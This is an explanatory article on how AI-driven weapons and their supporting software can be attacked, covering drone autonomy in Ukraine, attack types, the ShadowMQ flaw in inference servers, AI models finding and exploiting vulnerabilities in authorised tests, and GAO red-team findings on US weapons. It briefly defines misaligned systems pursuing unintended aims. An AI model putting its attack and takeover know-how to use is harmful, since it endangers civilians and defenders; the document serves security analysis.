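# Security holes in AI software and the hijacking of AI-driven weapons

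## How an AI-driven weapon works and where an attacker can get in

An AI-driven weapon uses learned software for some of its navigation, searching, target recognition or engagement. Learned software takes its behaviour from examples, such as thousands of photographs of trucks, while ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. Small attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are probably the most common AI-driven weapons today, but some cruise missiles and uncrewed jets are also AI-driven. Like other computer programs, the software in these weapons contains mistakes, some of which let an outsider interfere with it.

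A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not authorise. A bug that only wastes battery is a vulnerability only if an outsider can trigger it at will. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability. People often blur the two terms. Vignard's 2017 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, quotes a dictionary entry that lets "exploit" mean the flaw as well. The difference matters in practice because a flaw can sit in a program for years before anybody works out how to use it. The *attack surface* is the set of points where an outsider's data or commands can reach a system. It includes antennas and also camera lenses, because anyone can put something in front of a lens.

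### How much autonomy weapons have in late 2026

Most of the AI at the front does one narrow job. A pilot flies the drone, finds a target on a video screen and marks it; software then keeps the target in view and steers the last stretch. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test its reporters watched outside Kyiv, in which the pilot picked out an old car on a dirt road, saw a red flash that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the stick. The software on that model takes over for the final 500 metres. Both armies use the technique routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year. That rise is hard to interpret without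 the starting number, and the ministry is judging its own programme.

Some weapons go further and choose the target themselves. In a June report for the Institute for the Study of War, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Stepanenko (2025) described Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop and deploy AI drones. By the following April, Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, thought it likely that Russia had already sent a fully autonomous drone into combat, a small attack drone called the V2U. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, and they carried a computer powerful enough to run recognition software.

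On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Its crew had sent it towards a petrol station without designating a target, and its software chose what to hit. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Ukraine has such weapons too. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*).

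Rob Lee, of the American Foreign Policy Research Institute, says that as of December some of Russia's AI drones act entirely alone while others combine remote and automatic control. He adds that their target recognition produces many false positives and should never run without a human, according to OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*. Accounts disagree about the Shahed, the long-range attack drone whose Russian versions are called Geran, and wreckage can settle the question only when the drone's computer survives. A Ukrainian general reported object recognition aboard one variant in 2025, but in September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, still described AI targeting on Shaheds as a future development, in an interview summarised in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026).

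Larger forces have moved more slowly. The US Air Force describes the first two uncrewed jets in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme as semi-autonomous. In October, an F-22 pilot gave one of them general directives in flight, and its software carried them out. British defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

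### One drone, part by part

The Zaporizhzhia drone is a good example because its builders left its computer unencrypted, so Ukrainian investigators could read what was on it. It was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft, and flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted anything. Each part of such a weapon acts on information that it can check only weakly or not at all.

The first is the *ground station*, the computer a crew uses to prepare the flight. Before launch, the crew loads the drone with a route, pictures of the terrain and the software that recognises targets. The drone treats all of this as coming from its owner. An intruder on the ground station could therefore send every drone the crew launches to the wrong place without touching any of the aircraft.

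The Molniya carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer sold to students and start-ups from $249. Such a board normally runs a version of Linux as its *operating system*, the layer that starts the other programs and passes data between them and the hardware. Those programs rely completely on the operating system. If malformed data from a memory card or a modem triggers a flaw in it, an intruder may gain control of every program that runs on it, and the camera program will process a doctored picture as if it were real.

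The V2U's *sensors* include a 14-megapixel camera and a laser rangefinder, EurAsian Times reports, and any drone also needs sensors for its own tilt and acceleration. All of these sensors measure physical signals regardless of who produced them. Bondar notes that V2Us appear to coordinate in groups using visual markings, so a false marking could in principle mislead a neighbouring drone.

*Navigation* software turns these readings into a position. The V2U uses satellite signals until jamming blocks them, then compares live video with stored pictures of the ground. The satellite receiver accepts the signal as genuine, so a convincing fake would send the drone to the wrong place. Picture-matching depends on the ground still looking as it does in the stored pictures, so snow or smoke can spoil the match even without an attack.

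*Flight control* is a small, fast program that converts a command to go somewhere into motor speeds and rudder angles many times a second. It accepts the position from navigation and the readings from the motion sensors as correct. If it receives a false height, it will correct an error that does not exist and may fly the aircraft into the ground, even though the program is working as designed.

Near the petrol station, the *learned model* took over the choice of target. Developers train such a model on thousands of images until it can sort what the camera sees into categories such as "military truck" or "person", as International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains. At Zaporizhzhia the category was most likely propane tanks. The model does not check whether the camera image or its training images have been altered. An attacker can therefore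 change the scene so that the model misreads a target, or change the training data so that it misreads targets for as long as it stays in use.

The Molniya had no antenna for communicating with an operator, but most drones have a *radio link*. According to Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete*, the jet-powered Geran-5 carries 3G and 4G modems and a Raspberry Pi, a computer popular with hobbyists. A receiver accepts commands from anyone who transmits in the right format or, where the link has cryptographic protection, anyone who has the key. The drone will therefore act on a false command that passes this check.

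*Update servers* distribute new software to weapons already in service. For the US jets, this may include the software that flies them, which the Air Force has separated from the airframe. One model has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight. The separation lets the owner load new tactics without rebuilding the jet, but it also lets whoever controls the server, or the key that marks an update as genuine, replace the software that flies it.

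All of these depend on *suppliers*. Bondar traced 705 AI-relevant components from Russian unmanned systems and found that more than half came from US-based companies, including 69 percent of the memory hardware and 57 percent of the processors. These are mostly commercial parts. Nvidia says that it does not sell the Jetson in Russia and cannot track a board after its sale, though many resellers offer used boards. A weapon-maker who buys from a reseller has little way of knowing who handled the board before it arrived. Vignard pointed out in 2017 that armies add security afterwards to civilian parts whose designers never planned for an enemy, and that a weakness in such a part may be a mistake or a deliberate back door.

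### Denial, diversion and takeover

"Attacker" here means whoever works against the weapon, and that may well be the people defending a city from it.

A *denial* attack stops a system from working. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. Jamming requires no knowledge of the drone's software, because the jammer's signal only has to be stronger than the pilot's at the drone's receiver.

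*Diversion* changes where a system goes or what it reacts to, without giving the attacker command of it. People in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to throw off image recognition. They learned what the drones look for from the unencrypted module. But a drone that fails to recognise one tank may fly on and find another, so diverting a weapon is not enough to control where it ends up. Some diversion needs no false data. Vignard quotes a definition of "behavioral hacking" as taking advantage of a machine's predictable habits to trick it into acting in a certain way.

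*Takeover* is an attack after which the system carries out the attacker's commands. The clearest example in Vignard's paper is Stuxnet, the malicious program that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility by making them spin out of control. She gives no recorded case for autonomous weapons, but describes a scenario in which an adversary turns the weapon on civilians, on critical infrastructure or on the side that launched it. She adds that after one such event, the owner might ground every weapon of that class while investigators worked out whether a malfunction, a human error or an attack was to blame. A single takeover could therefore cause denial on a larger scale than any jammer could.

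Commanding the weapon is also much the hardest of the three attacks. The attacker has to reach some point on the attack surface with either a stolen key or an exploit that works on the exact software version aboard. They have to know the internal commands well enough that the weapon obeys instead of crashing, and keep control until the strike without the owner noticing. The Molniya is harder still to command because it has no radio to receive orders after launch. An attacker would need to plant the orders beforehand, through the ground station, an update or a supplier. Reading the contents of a wrecked module helps a great deal with fooling the next drone but less with commanding it, since the enemy still holds that drone.

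A *compromised system* is one that an unauthorised party has altered, deceived or taken command of. A drone that follows a fake satellite signal is compromised, even though its code is unchanged.

A *misaligned system* pursues aims that its makers and owners did not intend, without an outsider directing it. This can happen because developers train the system with examples and rewards, and it may learn aims other than the ones they had in mind.

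A *merely faulty system* fails without an intruder or a goal of its own. The Zaporizhzhia drone appears to be an example. It headed for the kind of object its makers had trained it to attack, failed to clear an apartment building on the way and exploded beside people sheltering below. An observer on the street could not have told which of the three kinds of failure this was.

### What autonomy gives and what it costs

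Jamming explains most of the push towards autonomy. A drone without a control link has no link to jam or seize, and its transmissions cannot reveal the operator's location. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* concludes that the V2U is essentially impossible to jam and that the only options are to shoot it down or hide from it. That is right about the control link but too strong about the drone as a whole, because the V2U still has a camera and a stored map. The sheeting around the propane tanks is an attempt to attack it through the camera.

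Jamming did not stop a Russian drone attack that killed at least nine people in Kyiv on 2 December 2026. According to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Beskrestnov said that one electronic "dome" over the capital blocks satellite navigation and another blocks radio control, so autonomous Shaheds now hit the city practically "at random". Some keep looking for a target until they run out of fuel, and others may strike without having identified anything precisely. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, also reports Beskrestnov's point that electronic warfare can neither shoot these drones down nor redirect them.

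An autonomous drone uses software for the recognition and judgement that a radio-linked drone can leave to a person watching a screen. It must therefore carry a trained model, the libraries that run it, an operating system that can support both, and a store of terrain images. This replaces one well-understood way in for an attacker, the radio, with several less familiar ones.

Vignard's paper is an early and unusually full account of what follows from this. She argues that everything that runs on software is open to attack or manipulation, and that the longer a weapon stays deployed, especially out of contact, the more time an adversary has to find a flaw and use it undetected. She cites Heartbleed, a flaw that sat in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it, and an estimate that such flaws last ten months on average before someone finds and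 repairs them. She also asks whether an owner who learns of a flaw in a weapon that is already out of reach could patch it remotely, recall the weapon or at least make it shut down safely. Any channel that lets the owner do these things is also a channel that an enemy can try to use.

The worry about long flights applies less to the drones now in use. A V2U stays up for an hour at most, which leaves an attacker little time to find a flaw while it flies. But the design has been in combat since February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence had taken one apart by that June. The risk therefore depends mainly on how long a given version of the software stays in service while the other side studies the wreckage.

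Vignard's last group of concerns is about whether operators would notice a fault or an attack. If a weapon works where communications fail, its operators cannot easily know whether it is behaving properly or whether someone has tampered with it. Even operators who can watch it may misjudge what they see. She gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that in 2016 made a move against a human champion so strange that experts called it "non-human". Operators who have grown used to such surprises from a weapon can no longer rely on odd behavior as a sign of an intruder. The drones of 2026 have a simpler version of this problem. When recognition software already produces as many false positives as Lee describes, a few more caused by an enemy will look like ordinary errors.

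## Why large AI software keeps its security holes

An enemy who studies a captured drone for months can only use holes that its makers left in the software. The makers look for holes before they ship the software and repair the ones they find, but they still miss some because testing cannot prove that none are left.

### What a passed test leaves open

Testing can reveal flaws in a program but can't practically rule them out, because each test shows how the program handles one input and little about the others, which are far too many to try. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion every second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Software that processes camera images has far more possible inputs, since a single frame holds much more data than two numbers. A mathematical proof can cover every input, but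 engineers have managed one only for fairly small programs.

FFmpeg, a free program that decodes video for nearly every major online service, is among the most thoroughly tested programs. Much of the testing is *fuzzing*, in which researchers feed the program millions of random files and watch for crashes. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old hole in FFmpeg. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the cause. FFmpeg cuts each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. One very high number in the table marks blocks that don't belong to a slice yet. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice gets that number. A malicious file can contain enough slices to reach it, and FFmpeg then treats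 an empty position as part of the picture and writes outside its own memory.

Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic. They could have caught it only by running the line with one particular slice number, which random files almost never produce. The mistake dates from 2003 but was harmless until programmers reorganised the code around it in 2010, so a tester who cleared that code in 2009 would have been right. Anthropic's team thinks an attacker would struggle to turn this hole into a working exploit.

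Mythos also found a 27-year-old hole in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls run because of its reputation for security. The hole combined two mistakes in the code that tracks which data has arrived, and it let a stranger crash the machine over the network. One mistake was normally harmless and the other normally unreachable, so testing for either alone would have shown nothing wrong.

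### Counting what remains

Suppose, using illustrative figures rather than data from a real weapon, that a weapon and its ground equipment run on 5 million lines of code, and testing leaves 0.5 defects per thousand lines, or 2,500 in total. Most of these defects will only annoy the user, but if an outsider can exploit 5 percent of them, the software has 125 security holes. Fixing 90 percent of those still leaves about 12.

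The attacker has the easier job because he needs to find only one hole. A defender with a 90 percent chance of finding each of the 125 holes has about two chances in a million of finding them all (0.9 to the power of 125), and would miss about 12 on average. An attacker with only a 10 percent chance of finding each of those 12 has about a 72 percent chance of finding at least one. To be 95 percent sure that no hole remained, the defender would need a 99.96 percent chance of finding each one.

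These results depend heavily on the assumed rates. If the defect rate and the exploitable share were both ten times lower, the software would start with one or two holes, and the same repair effort would probably leave none. A small, carefully written program may therefore have no holes. The pessimistic result applies to large programs, such as recognition software running on a full operating system.

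A hole is useful to an attacker only if an outsider's data can reach it and exploiting it does something the attacker wants. Good software also has several layers of defence, so one hole may not be enough. Mythos had to combine four vulnerabilities to break out of one web browser. But combining vulnerabilities also makes minor ones dangerous. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said in DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) that defenders used to concentrate on critical vulnerabilities, whereas AI now lets an attacker chain together ones that look insignificant.

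Testers can estimate how many flaws they have missed by comparing two separate searches. Suppose one team finds 50 flaws and another finds 40, with 20 on both lists. The second team caught 40 percent of what the first team found, so its 40 flaws are probably about 40 percent of the total. That suggests 100 flaws, 30 of which neither team found. The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for anyone to find, because both lists then consist mostly of the easy ones.

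A modern system may contain 300 software components from different suppliers. If each is 99 percent likely to be free of holes, the chance that all 300 are is only about 5 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require each component to be 99.98 percent likely to be free of holes. This calculation assumes that holes occur independently in each component, but programmers copy from each other, so holes come in clusters. Clustering raises the chance that a given system has no holes, but an attacker who understands one hole may be able to use it against many products.

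### ShadowMQ, a hole that programmers copied

The Hacker News (2025) reports that researchers at the security company Oligo Security described such a cluster in November 2025. It affected *inference servers*, the programs that load a trained AI model and answer requests to it. A large model often runs across several machines that constantly send each other messages. The affected programs used a library called ZeroMQ to send these messages and pickle, a standard Python tool, to unpack them.

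Pickle can rebuild almost any Python object, which makes it convenient but also dangerous, because a pickled message can contain instructions that Python carries out while unpacking it. That is acceptable among programs that trust each other, but these servers accepted messages over the network without checking who had sent them. Anyone who could reach the connection could have run their own code on the server and, in effect, taken it over. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* lists six projects with this pattern.

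| Project | What its developers did |
|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with a format that carries only data, October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default, May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | Added a cryptographic check on each message, May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | Replaced pickle with another data format, June 2025 |
| SGLang | Had made only incomplete fixes when Oligo wrote |
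| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft research) | Had not fixed it when Oligo wrote |

SGLang's vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo reports no similar evidence of copying for Meta or Nvidia. Their programmers may have chosen the same convenient function independently, especially since its documentation rarely warns about the danger.

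Copying a file is worse for security than sharing a library. When several products use one library, its maintainers can fix a flaw once, and every product gets the fix with its next update. A fix to a copied file's original does not automatically reach the copy. The vLLM developers' fix in May 2025 changed nothing in SGLang, whose own list of users includes Nvidia, Oracle Cloud and xAI.

Oligo also found thousands of unencrypted ZeroMQ connections on the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working AI servers. The number of vulnerable connections could be lower, since most uses of ZeroMQ may be safe, and Oligo has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells a product that detects this kind of attack. Still, four developers took the flaw seriously enough to fix it. Oligo's account does not discuss weapons, and a small attack drone does not need a program that serves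 language models, but command software that uses a language model to sort reports or draft plans might well contain such a program.

Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 212 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in inference and serving software in the first eight months of 2026. Nearly a quarter arose because the software did not verify who was connecting, or because attackers could trick the server into sending requests for them. Only a handful of flaws in AI-related software have confirmed victims so far.

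### What AI bug-finders have found

The best measurement of what AI can do about leftover flaws comes from a contest in which the organisers planted flaws for AI systems to find and repair. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code without human help. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems found 86 percent of the planted flaws in the final, up from 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier.

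The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, which is 80 percent of the flaws found and 68 percent of those planted. DARPA's announcement gives the repair rate as 68 percent of the flaws identified, but that figure matches the share of all planted flaws. The lower figure is the useful one for an owner, who cares about every flaw in the code. At that rate, the illustrative weapon with 125 holes would keep 40 of them.

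The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, 12 were in Java and six were in C. The teams supplied 11 patches for the Java flaws and none for the C flaws. The lack of C patches is worrying for weapons because operating systems are mostly written in C and similar languages, but six flaws is a small sample, and the systems handled planted flaws about equally well in both languages. Each task cost only about $152. After the final, DARPA paid the teams to keep searching, and by March they had found 83 more vulnerabilities, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

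Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked Mythos, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies of the model at once, each on a different file, starting with the files that the model rated most likely to contain one. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the 27-year-old hole cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

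Most of the work in an attack is turning a flaw into a working exploit, and this is where Mythos improved most. Given a set of flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times, though in a test setting without the outer barrier that a real browser has. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos to find a hole in the evening and had a complete exploit by morning, which used to require an expert.

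Anthropic is describing its own product here, and outsiders have been sceptical. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. His first point has some support. In June a start-up called depthfirst ran an AI agent over FFmpeg for about $1,000 and reported 21 previously unknown flaws, according to AI Central's newsletter *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026). Anthropic had already spent roughly ten times as much searching the same program. Some of the 21 may also be on Anthropic's unpublished list, but its search missed any that are not.

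The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether AI models can carry out a whole attack. It built a simulated company network, called a *range*, and divided the attack into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

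In May a newer version of Mythos finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The rise from three to six could be luck, since there were so few attempts. But the newer version also completed a second range, built around industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had done that before.

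Both ranges were easier than a real target. The models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. For a drone force, the nearest equivalent is the network around its ground stations and update servers.

### Whether defenders can use up the supply of holes

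Optimists point out that old flaws are finite. Each one that a defender fixes is gone from the latest version, and finding them has become cheap. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a Microsoft tool that took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to check each suspected flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Carlini and colleagues note that people once feared fuzzers would help attackers, but fuzzers now mostly help defenders. They expect the same of AI after a difficult transition.

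Firefox shows that this can work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos through the Glasswing programme. Mozilla owns its code, employs people to repair it and can send users an update quickly.

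Volunteers who maintain free software have done much worse. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Across all levels of severity, they had patched 97 of 1,596, according to figures from Anthropic's dashboard quoted in Openwall (2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reporting. Anthropic said it was still early and that it expected many more patches soon.

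Few fixes have followed, at least in Anthropic's public records. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by 2 November and only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. VulnCheck sells competing security information, and its comparison of fixes with all findings is unfair because maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not been told about. The breakdown in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) suggests that about 5,100 confirmed findings had reached maintainers, but 217 is still only about 4 percent of those. Anthropic's records probably also omit some fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic.

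Some of the reports are wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic says its bottleneck is the number of people who can check the findings. By October it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000. It has begun offering maintainers a scanner whose results they check themselves, which moves the bottleneck to the volunteers.

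New code also adds new holes. If the owner of the 5 million lines in the example adds 10 percent more code in a year at the same defect rate, that code brings 250 new defects and about 12 new holes, as many as remained after the entire repair campaign. AI increasingly writes the new code, and it makes mistakes too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of some 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found at least 62 percent of them vulnerable.

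Ghanem worries most that related models may both write and check the code. A checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the builder. Let *b* be the chance that the builder makes a mistake on a given task and *t* the chance that the checker misses it. The share of tasks on which a flaw gets past both is the product of the averages of *b* and *t*, plus the covariance of *b* and *t*. The covariance is positive when the builder and checker tend to fail on the same tasks.

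Suppose two systems must both fail for a flaw to get through, and each fails on 10 percent of tasks. If their failures are independent, a flaw gets through on 1 percent of tasks. Now suppose a tenth of the tasks are hard, and each system independently fails on 55 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Each still fails on 10 percent of tasks overall, but a flaw now gets through on 3.25 percent. Human programmers share blind spots too. In a classic experiment with 27 independently written programs, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ghanem hypothesizes that AI makes this worse when it builds, defends and tests the same software, but this has not yet been measured. He proposes adding tools that work differently, such as fuzzers and proofs, for the kinds of flaw they cover.

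### Why weapons get their repairs late

Attackers compare the code before and after a patch to find the hole it fixed, then attack whoever has not yet installed the update. Security researchers call a hole that already has a patch an *n-day*, while a *zero-day* is one that the software's makers do not know about. Turning an n-day into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos did it alone for several Linux flaws, starting from little more than each flaw's public reference number and the change that fixed it. One exploit took under a day and cost under $2,000.

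Attackers can start exploiting a security hole weeks before many organisations fix it. An AI research agent found a hole in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, Help Net Security reports. Five more groups followed within the week. Many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws, according to Bloomberg Opinion.

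Weapons take even longer to secure. The Pentagon's deadline for *zero trust*, in which a network checks every request, even from inside, is 2027 for office networks. For weapons, 2030 is the target for starting to introduce it, according to UA.News' *Pentagon names 2030 as target for cyber protection of weapons*. A US Coast Guard official said that certifying a gun system takes 15 years and that some hardware changes require opening the ship's hull. That figure is for a whole system, not a patch, but it helps explain why owners are reluctant to change a system once it has been certified. Stanton said that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades.

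There are also good reasons to patch slowly. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase within about a week. In *Bugmageddon?*, Hendrix and Faler (2026) take these outages as a sign that rushed patches are breaking things. A faulty update to a weapon could crash it or leave its crew defenceless. Stanton wants faster patching, but he refuses to let an AI agent change network settings in ways he does not understand, because a soldier under fire may be relying on a radio connected to that network.

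The code in weapons, unlike FFmpeg's, is usually secret, but this hinders attackers less than it might seem. Mythos can also work on programs without their source code, and wreckage sometimes provides a copy of the software, as it did at Zaporizhzhia. Much of the software a weapon runs is not secret. A drone with an ordinary Linux computer on board, for example, contains code whose flaws and patches are public. If its owner installs updates a year late, the enemy can look up a year's worth of holes that the drone still has. Defenders who use AI to find and fix holes in Linux make that list longer.

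There is still little evidence that attackers are gaining from this. Google's researchers saw attackers exploit 141 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. That was only 0.23 percent of them, but more than in the whole of 2025. VulnCheck found that attackers had used just two of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic. These counts include only attacks that someone noticed, and a state saving a hole in an enemy's weapon for wartime would take care to keep it secret. The low counts are therefore reassuring about ordinary crime but provide little evidence about weapons.

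Cheap one-way drones partly avoid the delay in fixing software. Nobody patches a drone that flies once, but the factory can load newer software onto the next batch, so a fix can reach the front as quickly as new drones do. Ships and crewed aircraft stay in service for decades, and much of their software was already old when AI began searching for holes.

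## What testers found in American weapons and command software, 2012 to 2026

The best public evidence of how easily an intruder could take over a modern weapon comes from the Pentagon's *red teams*, testers who attack a system with its owner's permission. Their reports on individual weapons are secret. But the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, read a selection covering weapons tested between 2012 and 2017 and published what it could in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018).

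### Full control in a day

The auditors looked at the Pentagon's largest programmes, which include aircraft, ships, combat vehicles and satellites. Most were still in development. Nearly all of those that had gone through *operational testing*, the late trials that help officials decide whether to field a weapon, had flaws serious enough to threaten their missions.

In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, which shows that the builders had neglected one of the simplest protections. As one Pentagon test official told GAO, such times mean little against an enemy who is willing to spend months on a weapon and won't care whether a password lasts hours or days. On several weapons, the builders had installed commercial or open-source software and kept its default password,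 which anyone could look up on the internet, so the testers didn't need to guess.

Once inside, the testers could often move through the rest of the system. One team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens live and manipulated the system while the operators worked. Another made a message pop up telling users to insert two quarters to continue. An attacker with the same access might display a false warning or hide a real one. Scanning a system, a basic way to find out what is running on it, unintentionally shut down parts of some weapons, and one test ended over safety concerns after a scan.

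Some of the weapons had sensible protections that failed because of a mistake elsewhere. One system would have passed a checklist inspection for access control, because it limited each user to the permissions for their role. But its parts exchanged messages without encryption, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password on the internal network and log in with them.

The operators rarely noticed the testers. One team worked inside a weapon for several weeks without being detected, and another went unnoticed even though it was making as much noise as it could. One weapon had an intrusion detector that spotted the testers, but its warning light was always red and the operators had learned to ignore it. On another weapon, the testers forced a reboot, which is a brief denial-of-service attack. The operators didn't suspect anything because the system often crashed for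 no apparent reason. A drone's usual false positives could hide an attack in the same way.

Even operators who knew about an attack could not always stop it. In one test, operators tried to block the intruders, who easily got around the block. In another, operators needed outside help to restore the system.

Probably the most damning finding is that one weapon's programme office had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. Testers who returned to the weapon used the old flaws to take control again. Officials said that they had found a solution but that nobody had put it in place, and they blamed the contractor.

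Some weapons did better. One kept out remote attackers, but not *insiders*, who have a login, or *near-siders*, such as visitors touring a ship, who have no login but can physically reach the equipment.

### Whether the tests were fair

GAO's auditors also interviewed officials from nine programme offices, the teams that manage the development of each weapon. Many thought their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested, and cited the protections they had installed as evidence. Other officials doubted the bad test results they had seen. Officials from one programme complained that the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have, and officials from another complained that the testers had asked for design details.

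Test organisations and the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects American military systems, rejected the complaint. They give testers inside information to make up for the months of spying that an enemy with no deadline, and possibly plenty of money, could do first. This is a good answer when the enemy is a state that could steal the design or capture a weapon, but a weaker one for less capable attackers. The one-hour break-in may be a poor guide to how long an outsider would have needed, though inside information doesn't explain why a weapon had a default password.

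GAO thought the tests were more likely to miss problems than to exaggerate them. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Suppose a team has a 10 percent chance of finding a well-hidden flaw in 41 hours. If its chances stayed the same for each further 41 hours, it would have a better than 99 percent chance of finding the flaw in a working year of 2,000 hours. Real searches slow down as people run out of ideas, so the true figure is lower, but a weapon that a patient enemy would break into could still easily pass a short test.

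Testers also look for the easiest way in and have little reason to look for a harder one once they have control. They were not allowed to attack some routes, including the contractor's corporate network that one weapon used. The tests GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts and generally left out industrial control equipment. Most imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. The Pentagon's list of known vulnerabilities is therefore probably only a fraction of the real total.

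However, a flaw that testers find during development may be gone by the time soldiers receive the weapon. The Pentagon has also tightened its rules, telling testers in 2014 to treat cyber threats as rigorously as any other threat and making cybersecurity a requirement for every programme in 2017. GAO acknowledged that the weapons tested by 2017 mostly reflected the older rules, because weapons take a long time to develop. Newer weapons may be better protected, though GAO also found that the Pentagon struggled to hire security specialists and to share information about vulnerabilities between programmes. Without that sharing, one office can fix a flaw while another fields a weapon with the same flaw.

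GAO kept the names and number of the tested weapons secret, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate or check whether a particular weapon has improved. The findings cover only the United States, and countries that do not publish such audits may have weapons that are just as vulnerable or more so. Few weapons from 2012 to 2017 contained machine-learning software. The testers got in through poorly protected passwords and unencrypted messages, weaknesses that could also expose an AI-driven weapon, but they did not try to fool a model that recognises targets.

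### Fewer people to check the tests

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees this testing. Congress set up the office in 1983, and it reports to Congress every year on the largest weapon programmes. The armed services have their own test organisations, and DOT&E is supposed to make sure their tests are adequate.

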